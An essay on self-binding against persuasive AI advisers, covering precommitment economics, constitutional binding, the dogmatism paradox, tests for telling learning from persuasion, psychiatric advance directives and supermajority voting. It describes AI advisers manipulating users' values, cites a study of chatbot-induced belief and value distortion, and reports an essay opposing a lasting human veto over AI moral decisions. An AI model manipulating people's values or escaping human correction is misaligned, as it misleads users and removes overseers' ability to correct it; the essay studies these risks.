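The exact condition is that F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) never falls as θ rises, up to the need at which the limit starts to bind. Here F(θ) is the share of cases with a need of θ or less, and f(θ) is how common needs near θ are. Roughly, larger needs must not become rare too suddenly. If they do, the earlier self can improve on a simple limit by also removing some options below it, because this moves more people to lower spending than to higher. When temptation is weak, almost any pattern of needs meets the condition.

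Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two other results in Amador and colleagues' paper. They showed that the best arrangement can include deliberate waste, which economists call money-burning, in cases where the original paper had ruled it out, and that the waste can even fall on the person with the greatest need. Waste can be useful because it deters people with only a slight need from spending extra. A limit on changing one's mind could work similarly by letting people exceed it if they accept a burden, such as a long wait.

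For moral reflection, the model suggests that people should stay free to change their minds and, up to a limit, to act on the change. Anna could stop eating chicken the same day and give a tenth of her income to animal charities, but she could not sign over her house.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Amador and colleagues' saver knows the direction of temptation, so a limit on one side is enough. An adviser might push Anna in any direction, so she would have to limit the size of any action, whatever its purpose. The model also fixes the strength of temptation, whereas a persuasive adviser that had access to the limit could try to persuade everyone to go right up to it. Anna should therefore set the limit at a loss she could bear if the adviser succeeded.

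### When the binder is a society

Amador and colleagues suggest that their results also apply to public finance. Citizens value government spending, but their administrations value it more, so a constitution might cap it. The citizens who want the cap are different people from the officials it restrains.

Many writers have nevertheless described constitutions as self-binding. Rothwell quotes the American senator John Potter Stockton, who in 1871 called them "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments". The economist Friedrich Hayek compared a constitution to Peter when sober binding Peter when drunk. Elster suggested in 1979 that regular elections could be a way for the electorate to protect itself from its own impulsiveness.

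The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that the comparison overlooks disagreement. Peter, when sober, agrees with himself about drink, but citizens disagree about justice and rights even when they are calm and well informed. Under such disagreement, some people bind others, since those who lost the original vote never agreed to the restriction. A later majority that wants to lift it may have calmly come to share the losers' view. The main source for this objection is Waldron's *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998).

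Schelling raised a small version of the problem when he asked whether a majority may ban dessert in a dining room to discipline themselves. The diners who vote for the ban bind themselves, but those who like dessert and have no trouble stopping lose it because of other people's weakness.

Disagreement also affects the decision rule, because people on different sides will put different numbers into it. Suppose most citizens think animals matter little and, worried about persuasive advisers, propose requiring a two-thirds vote for any law giving animals rights. They might accept the numbers from the first example, in which the binding prevents a loss of 7.2 and causes a loss of 3.1. A minority who already believe that animals have rights will think that almost anyone who comes to share their view has learned something. If they set q at 0.95, the same binding prevents a loss of 1.2 and causes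 a loss of 3.85. They will therefore think the majority's precaution against manipulation makes a mistake harder to correct.

Elster himself gave up the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he called his remark about elections a mistake and wrote that "no electorate ever did anything of the kind". Rothwell quotes his two main reasons, which are that constitutions may bind other people rather than those who make them, and that they may not have the power to bind at all. Unlike Ulysses, a society has nobody outside it to enforce its constraints, and the judges and officials who enforce its constitution may be listening to the same advisers as everyone else.

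Rothwell thinks Elster gave up too soon. She says both sides of the debate assume that a real commitment must be self-imposed. Critics say citizens never chose their constitution, and defenders look for an indirect sense in which they did. Rothwell rejects the assumption and argues that whether someone is committed is often outside their control. Parfit allowed for something similar when he wrote that it perhaps makes sense to believe that people inherit their parents' commitments. If they can, a person's later self could inherit commitments too.

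This is a fair answer to the claim that a constitution can't commit people who did not choose it, but a weaker one to Waldron, who is concerned with who gets to decide. The minority in the animal rights example could accept that the two-thirds rule commits them and still object that their opponents wrote it to protect a view those opponents already held. They would have less reason to object to rules that make collective decisions possible, which Stephen Holmes used to defend constitutional precommitment. People born later have a further reason to object, because they had no vote.

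Waldron's objection is much weaker when people bind only their own conduct. A thousand people who fear the same adviser can each ask a friend to hold their savings for a month after they change their mind, without involving anyone who disagrees. But the long reflection concerns decisions people must make together, such as whether to settle other stars, and any rule that slows those decisions will also bind people who voted against the rule.

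## Whether self-binding blocks moral learning

A binding protects whatever values people hold when they adopt it. Some of those values will be mistaken, and people can't exclude them because they don't know which ones they are. In 1861, the United States Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have protected slavery in this way.

Several southern states had already left the Union, and Congress was trying to stop the break-up. According to the National Archives' *Unratified Amendments* (2020), a House committee proposed an amendment to protect slavery in January but could not win the necessary two-thirds. On 26 February, Representative Thomas Corwin of Ohio introduced his own version, now known as the Corwin Amendment. It forbade any later amendment that would let Congress abolish or interfere with slavery in a state. DocsTeach, the Archives' site for teachers, records that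 two-thirds of both houses had approved it by early March.

Abraham Lincoln opposed slavery, but in his inaugural address on 4 March he said he thought the Constitution already implied such a rule. A course handout from OLLI-DC quotes him as having "no objection to its being made express and irrevocable". War broke out before enough states could ratify the amendment, and in 1865 the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery.

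The Corwin Amendment might not have held as firmly as its supporters hoped. I-CONnect's *The Unamendable Corwin Amendment* points out that it did not forbid amendments to itself, so Congress and the states might later have repealed it and then abolished slavery. It would also have changed little in the short run, because fifteen of the 34 states allowed slavery and just over a quarter of the states can block any amendment. The extra protection would have mattered later, once enough free states had joined the Union to outvote the slave states. If most Americans had concluded by then that slavery was wrong, the amendment would have been an obstacle to abolition.

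Congress meant the amendment as a bargain with the South, and nobody proposed it out of fear of clever abolitionists. But a rule adopted out of that fear would have had the same effect, and the enslaved people who suffered because of the delay would have had no say in it.

### Changes that nobody can foresee

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) takes the objection much further. It argues that nearly every past society did things that now seem monstrous, and that it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. On this view, locking in present values would be like the ancient Egyptians forcing every later society to share theirs. The essay also argues that people will lose almost all of the future's possible value unless they correctly answer several very hard ethical questions, such as whether it is good to create extra happy people. Bentham's Bulldog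 guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that a world nobody steers by moral views would have less than a tenth of the compromise world's value.

The essay also describes a selection effect in which people accept the moral corrections they mind least, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones they most resist correcting. A binding could make this worse. People are most likely to suspect manipulation when a conclusion seems outrageous, so they may set the strictest limits where they have most to learn. Forethought raised a similar worry in a podcast on handing decisions to AI, that rejecting moral conclusions that look weird to humans could lock in something mediocre.

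A society can lose a lot by letting an adviser talk it out of its present values, even if those values would achieve less than a hundredth of what is possible. If it then does something irreversible, it loses the chance of finding better values later, so the loss from persuasion can be about as large as the gain from learning. The loss can be even larger if the new values lead to suffering on a vast scale, which Bentham's Bulldog also fears.

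These figures are guesses, and even Bentham's Bulldog would keep some restrictions. The essay proposes that AI systems first prove themselves on low-stakes decisions, and that humans ideally be able to take back control if the handover came too early. But it opposes a lasting human veto, which it compares to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison is weak because Carlsen's victories show that he is the better player, and moral philosophy has no equivalent. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, but still thinks it reasonably likely that AI can become good at finding them.

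### Resolving to ignore the evidence

A person who feels sure of their values may wonder why they should listen to arguments against those values. The dogmatism paradox is an extreme version of this thought. Saul Kripke raised it in lectures, and Gilbert Harman published it in *Thought* (1973).

Suppose Clara knows that smoking causes cancer. Any evidence against a true claim is misleading, so she knows that any evidence against this one is misleading. She doesn't want to be misled, so it seems she is entitled to decide now to ignore any such evidence she meets later. Each step looks reasonable, but if the argument works, people are entitled to close their minds about everything they know.

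Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. If Clara comes across a large, careful study that finds no link between smoking and cancer, she may no longer know that smoking causes it. She then no longer knows that the study is misleading, so she has lost her reason for ignoring it.

This explains why Clara can't dismiss the study once she has read it, but it doesn't rule out deciding beforehand not to read it. If she knows the truth now, she can foresee that misleading evidence might take that knowledge away. Kripke thought a policy of avoiding such evidence was sometimes sensible, for instance with defences of astrology.

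But someone who is confident and wrong can reason the same way. A slave-owner in 1861 might have said that he knew slavery was just and that abolitionist pamphlets could only mislead him. People who accept that they might be wrong have a strong reason to keep looking at evidence. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who weighs evidence correctly can never expect to make worse decisions by looking at free evidence first.

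Good's result depends on weighing the evidence correctly, which is hard when the source has selected it. Suppose Clara is 90 per cent confident in a moral view and then hears an argument against it that she can't answer. In ordinary reading, she might put her chance of meeting an argument that good at 50 per cent if her view is wrong and 5 per cent if it is right. Finding it there should then lower her confidence to about 47 per cent, by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence.

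Now suppose the argument comes from an adviser that searched for whatever would convince her. Such a search might find a convincing argument 95 per cent of the time if her view were wrong and 90 per cent of the time if it were right. Finding one should therefore lower her confidence only from 90 to 89.5 per cent. If she treats the argument like one she came across in ordinary reading, she will give up a view she had good reason to keep. If the same search finds nothing convincing, her confidence should rise to about 95 per cent.

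Clara should discount how convincing the argument feels, but she need not discount the facts she can check. If the adviser cites a study showing that injured chickens choose food containing painkillers, that study is evidence no matter who found it. She only has to remember that the adviser may have left out other studies.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends a policy much like this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). He describes finding the fringe historian Immanuel Velikovsky convincing, then Velikovsky's critics equally convincing, and then the replies to those critics. He concluded that if false arguments sound as good to him as true ones, he should keep his earlier view even when he can't find the flaw in a new argument. He applies this mainly to elaborate arguments in fields he knows little about.

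Alexander's policy works well for ancient history because he can fall back on historians, who mostly reject Velikovsky. On moral questions, the accepted view may be the mistake, as it was on slavery in Aristotle's Athens, and the policy would then preserve it. Alexander recognises this, and is glad that some people lack his caution, because they discover when something everybody takes for granted is wrong. A society can therefore do well with many cautious members, but it will learn much less if it binds the few who aren't.

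### Learning that looks unjustified beforehand

Even a fair-minded demand for good reasons in advance would block some moral learning. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks readers to imagine a one-time chance to become a vampire. Friends who are already vampires say that it is wonderful and that no human can understand it. But becoming vampires changed what they care about, so a human who does not yet share their tastes can't simply take their word for it.

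Paul argues that some real choices, such as having a first child, have the same structure. The experience teaches people something they could not have known beforehand, and it also changes what they want, so they can't work out in advance how good the result will be for them. She suggests they ask instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like.

Agnes Callard describes a slower kind of change in *Aspiration* (2018). A student takes a music appreciation class because she suspects classical music is worth loving, although it still bores her. She can't yet say what is good about it, since that is what she hopes to learn. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", meaning they anticipate a value she does not fully grasp. A rule that let people act only on reasons they could already defend would keep her out of the class.

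A manipulator can use the same reasoning. A cult can tell newcomers that they will understand once they have joined, and its members will confirm it. Callard's student has some protection because she changes gradually through her own effort and can drop the class if she still doesn't come to appreciate the music. That doesn't rule out manipulation, since cults can also draw people in gradually. But her case suggests that a binding should allow experiments that people can't fully justify, as long as they can abandon them.

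### Tests for telling learning from persuasion

A binding would do much less harm if a guardian could recognise moral learning and allow it. One possible test is whether the adviser would have moved people equally well in the other direction. The test doesn't work on a single person, because nobody can hear each side first, but researchers can randomly assign people to an adviser that argues for or against a view. Costello and colleagues did this with conspiracy theories and found that the AI moved people about as far in both directions. When that happens, most of the change is due to which side the adviser argued, and little is due to the merits of the view.

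An uneven result is harder to interpret, because a view that an adviser can persuade people of much more easily than its opposite may be better supported, or may just suit the people being persuaded. An adviser in South Carolina in 1861 would have found it far easier to reassure slave-owners about slavery than to turn them against it. The test can therefore show that an adviser is too persuasive to rely on, but passing it does not show that anyone has learned anything.

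Another test is whether people reach the same view without the adviser. Opposition to slavery passes this test fairly well. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against slavery in 1688, and enslaved people in many places knew it was wrong without a philosopher telling them. But many societies also came to accept slavery independently of one another, because their powerful members gained from it, so agreement is good evidence only if those who agree don't share a bias.

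Agreement between AI advisers is also a limited safeguard against error. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments might hand over power only under plans that the leading companies' AI systems all endorse, with outside investigators checking for collusion. That would help if a company had slanted its own system, but less if all the systems had picked up the same errors from similar training. Requiring people to reach the view unaided would be stricter, but it would defeat the main purpose of consulting an adviser, which is to learn what they would not have found alone.

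A guardian could also check whether a new view survives strong opposition. After the first adviser makes its case, an equally capable adviser would argue against it, with the same time and access to the person. Half the participants should hear the two sides in the opposite order, since some people may agree with whoever spoke last. If both halves reach the same view, the order did not decide the result. If the halves differ, the participants may be in the position Alexander described with Velikovsky and his critics.

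But stubborn people can pass this test without having learned anything. The slave-owner who throws away every pamphlet keeps his view despite all opposition. Both advisers may also miss the same consideration. The test is more useful if people also apply it to their present values, since otherwise only their new views have to pass it.

None of these tests can prove that a particular change of mind was learning. They are better for identifying unreliable advisers, and a person who keeps failing them with the same adviser has good reason to limit how far they act on its advice.

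In an interview with Forethought, Wei Dai said that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, by which he means understanding what philosophy is and which methods make progress in it. Human judgement is currently the only way to assess philosophical progress, and it may be easier for an AI to exploit that judgement than to make real progress. Dai expects that a solution could take several decades or more, based on the record of comparable fields such as the philosophy of mathematics.

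He may be asking for too much. Scientists made great progress before anyone had a satisfactory theory of scientific method, although they had experiments to correct them, which moral philosophers lack. Without a theory of philosophical method, people can still catch false claims and expose advisers that argue equally well for anything. But they can't confirm that an unfamiliar moral argument is sound, and those are the arguments for which they would most like to lift a binding.

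### What users regret and what they like

Researchers who study real conversations need a workable way to distinguish learning from persuasion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "value judgment distortion", in which an AI's values override the user's.

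They counted a distortion as having actually happened only if the user adopted a moral view from the AI and later regretted or disowned it because of the AI's influence. They did not count "genuine moral learning", where a user thinks an idea through and feels that the new view truly represents their values. Signs of it include pushing back during the conversation and saying "I've decided" rather than "you convinced me". They also allowed for people whose values shift because the AI corrected a factual mistake, as Ben's did when he learned that chickens feel pain.

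Sharma and colleagues want each person to discover their own values, so it makes sense for them to rely on whether a new view feels like the person's own. But whether people endorse a change is a separate question from whether the new view is better supported. Under their test, an adviser skilled enough to make people feel they had reached its conclusion themselves would seem to have taught them something. If an AI persuaded a planter that slavery was wrong, and he later returned to his old view and resented the AI for changing his mind, the test would count him as a victim of distortion.

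The researchers found no actual value distortion in the 1.5 million conversations. They warn that this does not show it is absent, since a case counted only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. For factual beliefs, the classifier could count users who came to believe something false whether or not they expressed regret. It found such cases in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and most of these users went on believing what the AI had told them. If people who take on bad values are similar, a test based on regret will miss most of them.

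Sharma and colleagues also measured the potential for distortion, for instance when users repeatedly asked the AI whether they or their partners were in the wrong. In more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, value judgments or actions received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Conversations where users had come to regret a value judgment were rated well below average, as expected, since regret was part of the definition.

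The comparison is limited because people who rate conversations may be unusual, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. Some may also have been right to defer. Still, the ratings are a reason not to let a guardian lift a binding just because the person is happy with the advice. Companies that train AI advisers on such ratings could also end up rewarding them for taking over people's judgement.

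### Binding action and binding thought

In Homer's story, wax keeps the crew from hearing the Sirens, while ropes let Ulysses listen but stop him from acting on what he hears. Clara's decision to ignore all evidence against her view restricts her thinking, as the wax does. A rule that made her wait a year before giving away her house would restrict only her actions, like the ropes, because she could still read and argue as much as she liked.

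Restricting thought damages moral learning more than restricting action does, because it also makes it harder to discover that the restriction was a mistake. If Clara refuses to hear any argument about animals, she will never find out that she should have listened. If she restricts only what she does, she can still conclude that the rule was wrong and try to meet its release condition. Meanwhile, other people can learn from her arguments.

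A restriction on action can still be disastrous. The Corwin Amendment would have left Americans free to think, write and preach against slavery, but would have stopped them from acting on their conclusions. Action and thought are also hard to separate completely. Callard's student has to take the class to learn what music is worth, and someone who wonders what they owe to strangers may learn more from a month in a refugee camp than from any adviser. A binding on action therefore blocks less learning if it restricts only actions that would be hard to undo and leaves people free to make small changes in how they live.

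Ropes, unlike wax, also leave Clara open to persuasion. She keeps talking to the adviser while she waits, so it has a year to persuade her that she should drop the rule.

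## Psychiatric advance directives

A commitment to act in a certain way is binding only if someone will enforce it even when the person who made it argues against it. Psychiatry has the most practical experience with enforcing such commitments. In a psychiatric advance directive, a person with a mental illness writes down, while well, how they want clinicians to treat them if they later become too ill to decide. Most directives only state preferences, but a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, tells clinicians to go ahead with treatment even if the person refuses it at the time.

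People with bipolar disorder have perhaps the clearest use for a psychiatric advance directive. They have episodes of depression and mania, and during mania they may feel elated and spend recklessly. According to Ruhr University Bochum (2023), some of them want treatment early because the law usually allows compulsory treatment only when there is a risk of significant harm to someone's health, and by then they may have done social and financial damage that they will regret.

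### How a self-binding directive works

Dutch law has provided for self-binding since 2008. The current rules are in the *Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (Wvggz, 2018), the act on compulsory mental health care.

Suppose Eva, who has bipolar disorder, has twice emptied her savings during manic episodes. She is well now, and she draws up a declaration with the clinician responsible for her care. It must describe the circumstances in which she should receive compulsory care, what the care may include and how long it may last. Eva names two warning signs: sleeping less than four hours a night and making offers on houses. She asks for admission to hospital and a particular drug, for three weeks at most. The declaration must also set out when the compulsory care ends, how long the declaration itself stays valid and which relatives or friends to contact. Eva chooses her brother, who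 noticed both earlier episodes before she did.

An independent doctor or other approved expert then states in writing whether Eva can weigh her own interests. Eva, her clinician and the care provider's medical director sign the declaration, and the medical director sends a copy to the public prosecutor, among others.

A year later, Eva's brother sees the warning signs and calls the clinic. The declaration alone does not allow anyone to treat her by force. This normally requires a judge's authorisation or, in a crisis, an order from the mayor. The prosecutor prepares the application to the judge, and a psychiatrist reports on Eva's condition after receiving her declaration. The psychiatrist must be independent of the care provider and not have treated her in the past year.

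The ordinary conditions for compulsory care still apply. Eva's behaviour must result from a mental disorder and cause serious harm or a considerable risk of it, and milder measures must be insufficient to prevent that harm. Serious financial damage counts as serious harm, so her offers on houses might qualify.

By now, Eva may insist that she has never felt better and wants to withdraw the declaration. The act allows this, but only through the procedure she used to make it, which includes the independent statement that she can weigh her interests. If she can't, the declaration stands. The doctor only has to decide whether Eva is fit to decide for herself, not whether the houses are a good investment.

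These checks take time. The prosecutor alone has up to four weeks to decide whether to go to the judge, and a manic person can spend a great deal of money in that time. In *Choosing to limit choice* (2012), Berghmans and van der Zanden had already warned, under the earlier Dutch law, that too many detailed rules could work against the patients they were meant to empower. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* makes a similar criticism of the Wvggz. After a first evaluation of the act, the Dutch government drafted amendments to strengthen patients' legal position and make the act more workable.

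### Advance choice documents in England and Wales

In England and Wales, the *Mental Health Act 2025* defines an advance choice document as a written statement of someone's decisions, wishes or feelings about future psychiatric admission or treatment. It applies if the person lacks capacity (the legal term for being able to make a particular decision) when the decision has to be made. Health bodies will have to offer people information and help writing one, although this duty was not yet in force when the act became law.

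Eva could use such a document to ask for early admission, but nobody would have to admit her. Clinicians must take it into account. NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts in England, says they will have to give a reason if they don't follow it.

A valid advance refusal of a particular drug carries more weight. Under the *Mental Health Act 2025*, clinicians need a "compelling reason" to give a detained patient a drug that the patient refused in advance. There is a compelling reason if no appropriate alternative exists or if the patient has refused every alternative too. Patients therefore have fairly good protection if they refuse one drug but accept another, and less if they refuse everything. A doctor appointed by the regulator must also certify that the treatment is appropriate, after consulting a nurse and one other professional. Some urgent treatment is exempt from these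 safeguards.

Only the Dutch declaration is a self-binding directive in the full sense, because Eva uses it mainly to constrain herself. The English document mainly constrains her clinicians, who can still depart from it.

### Why patients ask to be bound

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, used a survey that the charity Bipolar UK had sent in 2017 to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. Respondents were asked whether it was a good idea for people to want their advance plan respected even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode of illness. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed the survey, 77 per cent said yes and 10 per cent said no.

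Gergel and colleagues then analysed the written explanations of 565 respondents. Of the 463 who favoured self-binding, 411 gave distorted thinking during illness as a reason, and they generally described a definite switch from one state to another. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk. One supporter wrote that self-binding "gives back the power to me".

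Another person described how suicidal plans return with each episode and then seem convincingly like their true desires. This is a problem for tests like Sharma and colleagues', which rely on whether a view feels like the person's own, because the wishes some patients most want others to ignore feel entirely their own during an episode.

Past detention does not seem to have put people off self-binding, since 36 per cent of those in favour had been detained, compared with 25 per cent of those against. Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues (2019) analysed the same survey in *Why have I not been told about this?* and found that people who had been treated compulsorily, and people who trusted mental health services, were more likely to be interested in self-binding. They also found that 88 per cent of respondents wanted to plan for a loss of capacity, but 64 per cent had not done so.

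Half of the 65 people who rejected self-binding had practical worries, for instance that their plan would be out of date when they needed it. Twenty-six thought that what they want while ill can be valid. One of them wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another enjoyed mania, got important things done during it, and expected that a psychiatrist would press for treatment anyway.

Support among patients in general may well be lower. Only 5.6 per cent of the mailing list responded, and people already interested in planning ahead were probably more likely to do so. The question also said that "some people think" self-binding is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. And people seldom fill in questionnaires during a severe episode, so, as in Schelling's argument, we hear from only one of the two selves.

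### Trials of advance directives

The best trials have tested directives that state preferences but do not authorise force. In *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (2022), Tinland, Loubière and colleagues followed 394 adults in Lyon, Paris and Marseille for a year. All had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder and had been compulsorily admitted in the previous twelve months.

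The researchers randomly assigned 196 participants to receive a blank directive and an offer of help from a peer worker, someone with personal experience of mental illness whose job is to support other patients. The form had space for treatment preferences, early signs of relapse and ways of coping. The other 198 participants received their usual care and could write a directive if they wished. About 55 per cent of the first group completed a directive, compared with 7 per cent of the second.

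Over the year, 27.0 per cent of the directive group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9 per cent of the usual-care group. The share admitted to hospital at all was 35.7 per cent in the directive group and 39.9 per cent in the usual-care group, a difference that chance could explain. Everyone admitted in the usual-care group had at least one compulsory admission, while 17 of the 70 people admitted in the directive group had only voluntary ones. These figures fit Tinland and colleagues' suggestion that directives make people more willing to accept hospital care in a crisis.

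It is less clear that the documents themselves caused the difference. If the first group had had the second group's rate, about 25 more of its members would have had a compulsory admission. Yet only 29 people in the first group used their directive in a crisis, and clinicians followed it in 22 of those cases. To account for the whole difference, the directives would have had to prevent compulsory admission almost every time somebody used one. The conversations with peer workers may have helped in other ways, and chance may have enlarged the difference.

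CRIMSON, a trial of joint crisis plans in England, had a less encouraging result. The trial's protocol (Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues, 2010) describes a joint crisis plan as a statement of wishes for a future crisis, which the patient develops with the clinical team and an independent facilitator. An earlier, smaller trial had found that such plans reduced compulsory treatment. CRIMSON recruited 569 people with psychotic disorders from four health service trusts, and *Informed, advance refusals of treatment by people with severe mental illness* records that 221 of those offered a plan completed the process.

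CRIMSON did not reproduce the earlier trial's reduction in compulsory admissions. *Advance decision-making in mental health*, a review that proposes legal reforms, attributes the difference to who led the planning and how much clinicians engaged with it. In the earlier trial, a senior nurse whom most of the local teams knew led the planning, and most clinicians took part. In CRIMSON, the facilitators were more junior and unknown to the teams, and many clinicians did not really engage. This explanation is plausible, but people usually look for such explanations only after a disappointing result, and the first trial's result may have been due to chance. A 2019 meta-analysis of five trials, cited by Tinland and colleagues, still found that advance statements reduced the risk of compulsory admission by about a quarter.

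These results are weak evidence about whether self-binding works. Eva's declaration is meant to bring about compulsory care in some circumstances, so a trial that counts each compulsory admission as a failure would count her declaration as failing whenever it did what she wanted. A fairer trial would record, for example, how much money people lost during episodes and whether they renewed their directives after recovering. More crisis-planning research is under way, including a British feasibility trial to check whether a full trial would be practical. Johnson, Birken and colleagues (2024) set out its protocol in *A crisis planning and monitoring intervention to reduce compulsory hospital readmissions*.

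The evidence on self-binding itself comes mostly from interviews. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, Van Melle and colleagues (2023) interviewed Dutch patients and professionals with experience of self-binding declarations. The interviewees saw benefits such as earlier intervention, more autonomy and shorter periods of compulsory care. They also reported that it was hard to decide when a declaration should take effect, that it was not always available in a crisis, and that some patients were disappointed when professionals did not follow it.

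### Objections and replies

The American legal scholar Rebecca Dresser was an early critic of Ulysses contracts in psychiatry, in articles such as *Bound to Treatment* (1984). She objected that the contracts would let doctors confine people who did not meet the ordinary legal standard for compulsory treatment, based on a choice those people had since withdrawn. Patients can normally change their minds about treatment, and a signature from months earlier seems a weak reason to take that freedom away.

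One reply is to let a directive take effect only once the person has lost capacity. Most respondents in Gergel and colleagues' study seemed to assume this condition, and only twelve worried about clinicians acting too early. But people who are confident that their loss of capacity is obvious may be wrong about how it looks to others, and the Dutch interviews suggest that professionals find it hard to judge when capacity has been lost.

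The reply also has a drawback. If clinicians have to wait until the ordinary legal conditions are met, the directive may take effect too late to prevent the damage that led the person to write it. If they can act sooner, Dresser's objection applies again. The Dutch act mostly leaves this delay in place, since the declaration guides the people who decide on compulsory care but is not a legal ground for it. The declaration still helps Eva, because a psychiatrist who has never treated her can learn from it what her lost sleep has meant in the past.

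Another worry is that clinicians or relatives might push a patient into signing a directive, or use it to control the patient. One respondent with a controlling family feared what a permanent commitment might lead to. The Dutch rules address this with an independent check at the signing, an outside psychiatrist later on, and a fixed period of validity. These safeguards can't rule out pressure that the patient hides from the independent doctor. In the trials and interviews, though, the more common complaint is that clinicians overlook a directive or decline to follow it.

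According to Gergel and colleagues, the United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the concept of impaired decision-making capacity and calls for an end to involuntary treatment, although it supports people's right to plan ahead. Gergel and colleagues answer that many patients want to plan for involuntary treatment, and that refusing to let them also restricts their autonomy. This is a good argument for making directives available, but it does not show that clinicians are right to override a particular patient who is refusing treatment.

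Whether a directive should override a person's later refusal depends on which self has authority. Parfit's Russian nobleman raised the same question for his wife. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Self-binding directives* describes the treatment as fitting a person's will but not their current preferences. Anyone who uses this distinction has to explain why the calm person's wishes count as their will and the manic person's only as preferences. The respondent who valued their manic episodes would dispute that classification.

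In practice, Eva recovers between episodes and can review what her declaration led to, then keep, change or withdraw it. If she comes to think that her manic self was right, she can, while well, limit the declaration to depression. Her repeated agreement is better evidence than a single signature, though it still comes only from the self who is well.

### Illness and persuasion compared

Suppose Anna gave up chicken after her AI adviser told her a moving story, and she now fears the adviser will talk her into giving her house to an animal charity. She would want a declaration like Eva's, with her sister in the role of Eva's brother.

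Eva has been manic twice and knows how it starts. Anna may never have been talked out of her values before, or may have been without knowing it. She could list staying up late with the adviser and losing patience with friends as warning signs, but someone who has just discovered a serious moral mistake might behave the same way. Eva's sleeplessness suggests that she is ill whether or not the houses are a bargain, but Anna's excitement does not show whether the argument she has found is good or merely persuasive.

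Eva also expects to recover, while Anna may keep her new values for life and be glad of them. Some persuasion wears off, as most of the AI's effect on political opinions did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. That is a reason for Anna to spend time away from the adviser before acting. But the effect may not fade if she keeps talking to the adviser, and genuine learning can fade too.

Eva's declaration depends on a test of capacity, which would be of no use against persuasion. After being persuaded, Anna can still understand the facts, weigh them and explain her decision, perhaps better than before. If she had made a Dutch declaration, an independent doctor would find her capable and she could withdraw it the same day. Under Dutch law, serious harm includes endangering oneself by coming under someone else's influence. But compulsory care is possible only if the person's behaviour results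 from a mental disorder, and being convinced by an argument is not a mental disorder.

Psychiatrists are reliable outsiders partly because they can't catch mania from a patient. But Anna's sister could easily be persuaded of Anna's new view, by Anna or by the same adviser. If her sister then agrees that the house should go to the charity, that adds little evidence that Anna's new view is right.

Anna also has more to lose from being bound, because she consults her adviser in the hope of learning something. Eva can be nearly certain that her manic plans don't reflect moral learning.

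Several features of the Dutch declaration would still help Anna. Eva's brother can see her warning signs, and Anna's binding could likewise depend on visible actions. Anna's sister can tell whether Anna has put the house up for transfer, but would struggle to apply a rule against "being manipulated". The declaration also specifies and limits the treatment, and Anna's binding could cover only the house.

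The independent check at the signing, where a doctor asks whether Eva is well enough to bind herself, is worth copying. In Anna's case, someone should ask whether her adviser suggested the binding or helped to write it, because an adviser that had already changed her values could use a binding to preserve the change.

Anna could also borrow the rule that withdrawing a declaration takes the same steps as making one. She would pass any test of capacity, but she would at least have to explain herself to someone before the house was gone. That person should have no stake in the result and should not have been discussing the question with the same adviser, by analogy with the psychiatrist who has not treated Eva for a year. Anna can probably find such a person, which is much easier than finding a guardian for a whole society. She should also involve them in writing the rule, since CRIMSON's clinicians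 may have made little use of plans they had little part in making.

The end date matters more for Anna than for Eva. Eva's compulsory care can stop when she recovers, and the time limit is there in case something goes wrong. Anna has no recovery to wait for, and her sister can't reliably tell whether Anna has learned something, so the binding has to end on a fixed date even if Anna still wants to give the house away.

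## Supermajorities and separate voting bodies

Anna can ask an outsider to review her decision, but a society can't find one for every voter. Many constitutions therefore require a supermajority, a fixed share of the votes above half, to change the most important rules. The hope is that a bad argument may persuade many people but will seldom persuade two-thirds of them. Whether this works depends on how people come to make their mistakes.

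### Scattered mistakes

The best-known reason to trust large groups is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, state it for a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter must be competent, with the same chance p above one half of choosing correctly. The voters must also be independent, so that someone who already knows which option is correct learns nothing about one person's vote from another's. With an odd number n of voters, the chance that the majority is right is then

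Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. This chance rises towards certainty as the group grows.

If each voter is wrong 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote among 21 of them is wrong about 17 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among 101 is wrong about 2 per cent of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, describe such results as the technical core of arguments that democracies tend to make good decisions.

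A higher threshold gives extra protection against errors that members make independently. Suppose each member of a council of 21 has an independent 40 per cent chance of being persuaded by an unsound proposal. The council adopts the proposal 17 per cent of the time by simple majority, but only 1.2 per cent of the time if adoption takes 14 votes, or two-thirds. The higher threshold also blocks more sound proposals. If each member has a 60 per cent chance of supporting one, the council adopts it 83 per cent of the time by simple majority and only 35 per cent of the time by two-thirds.

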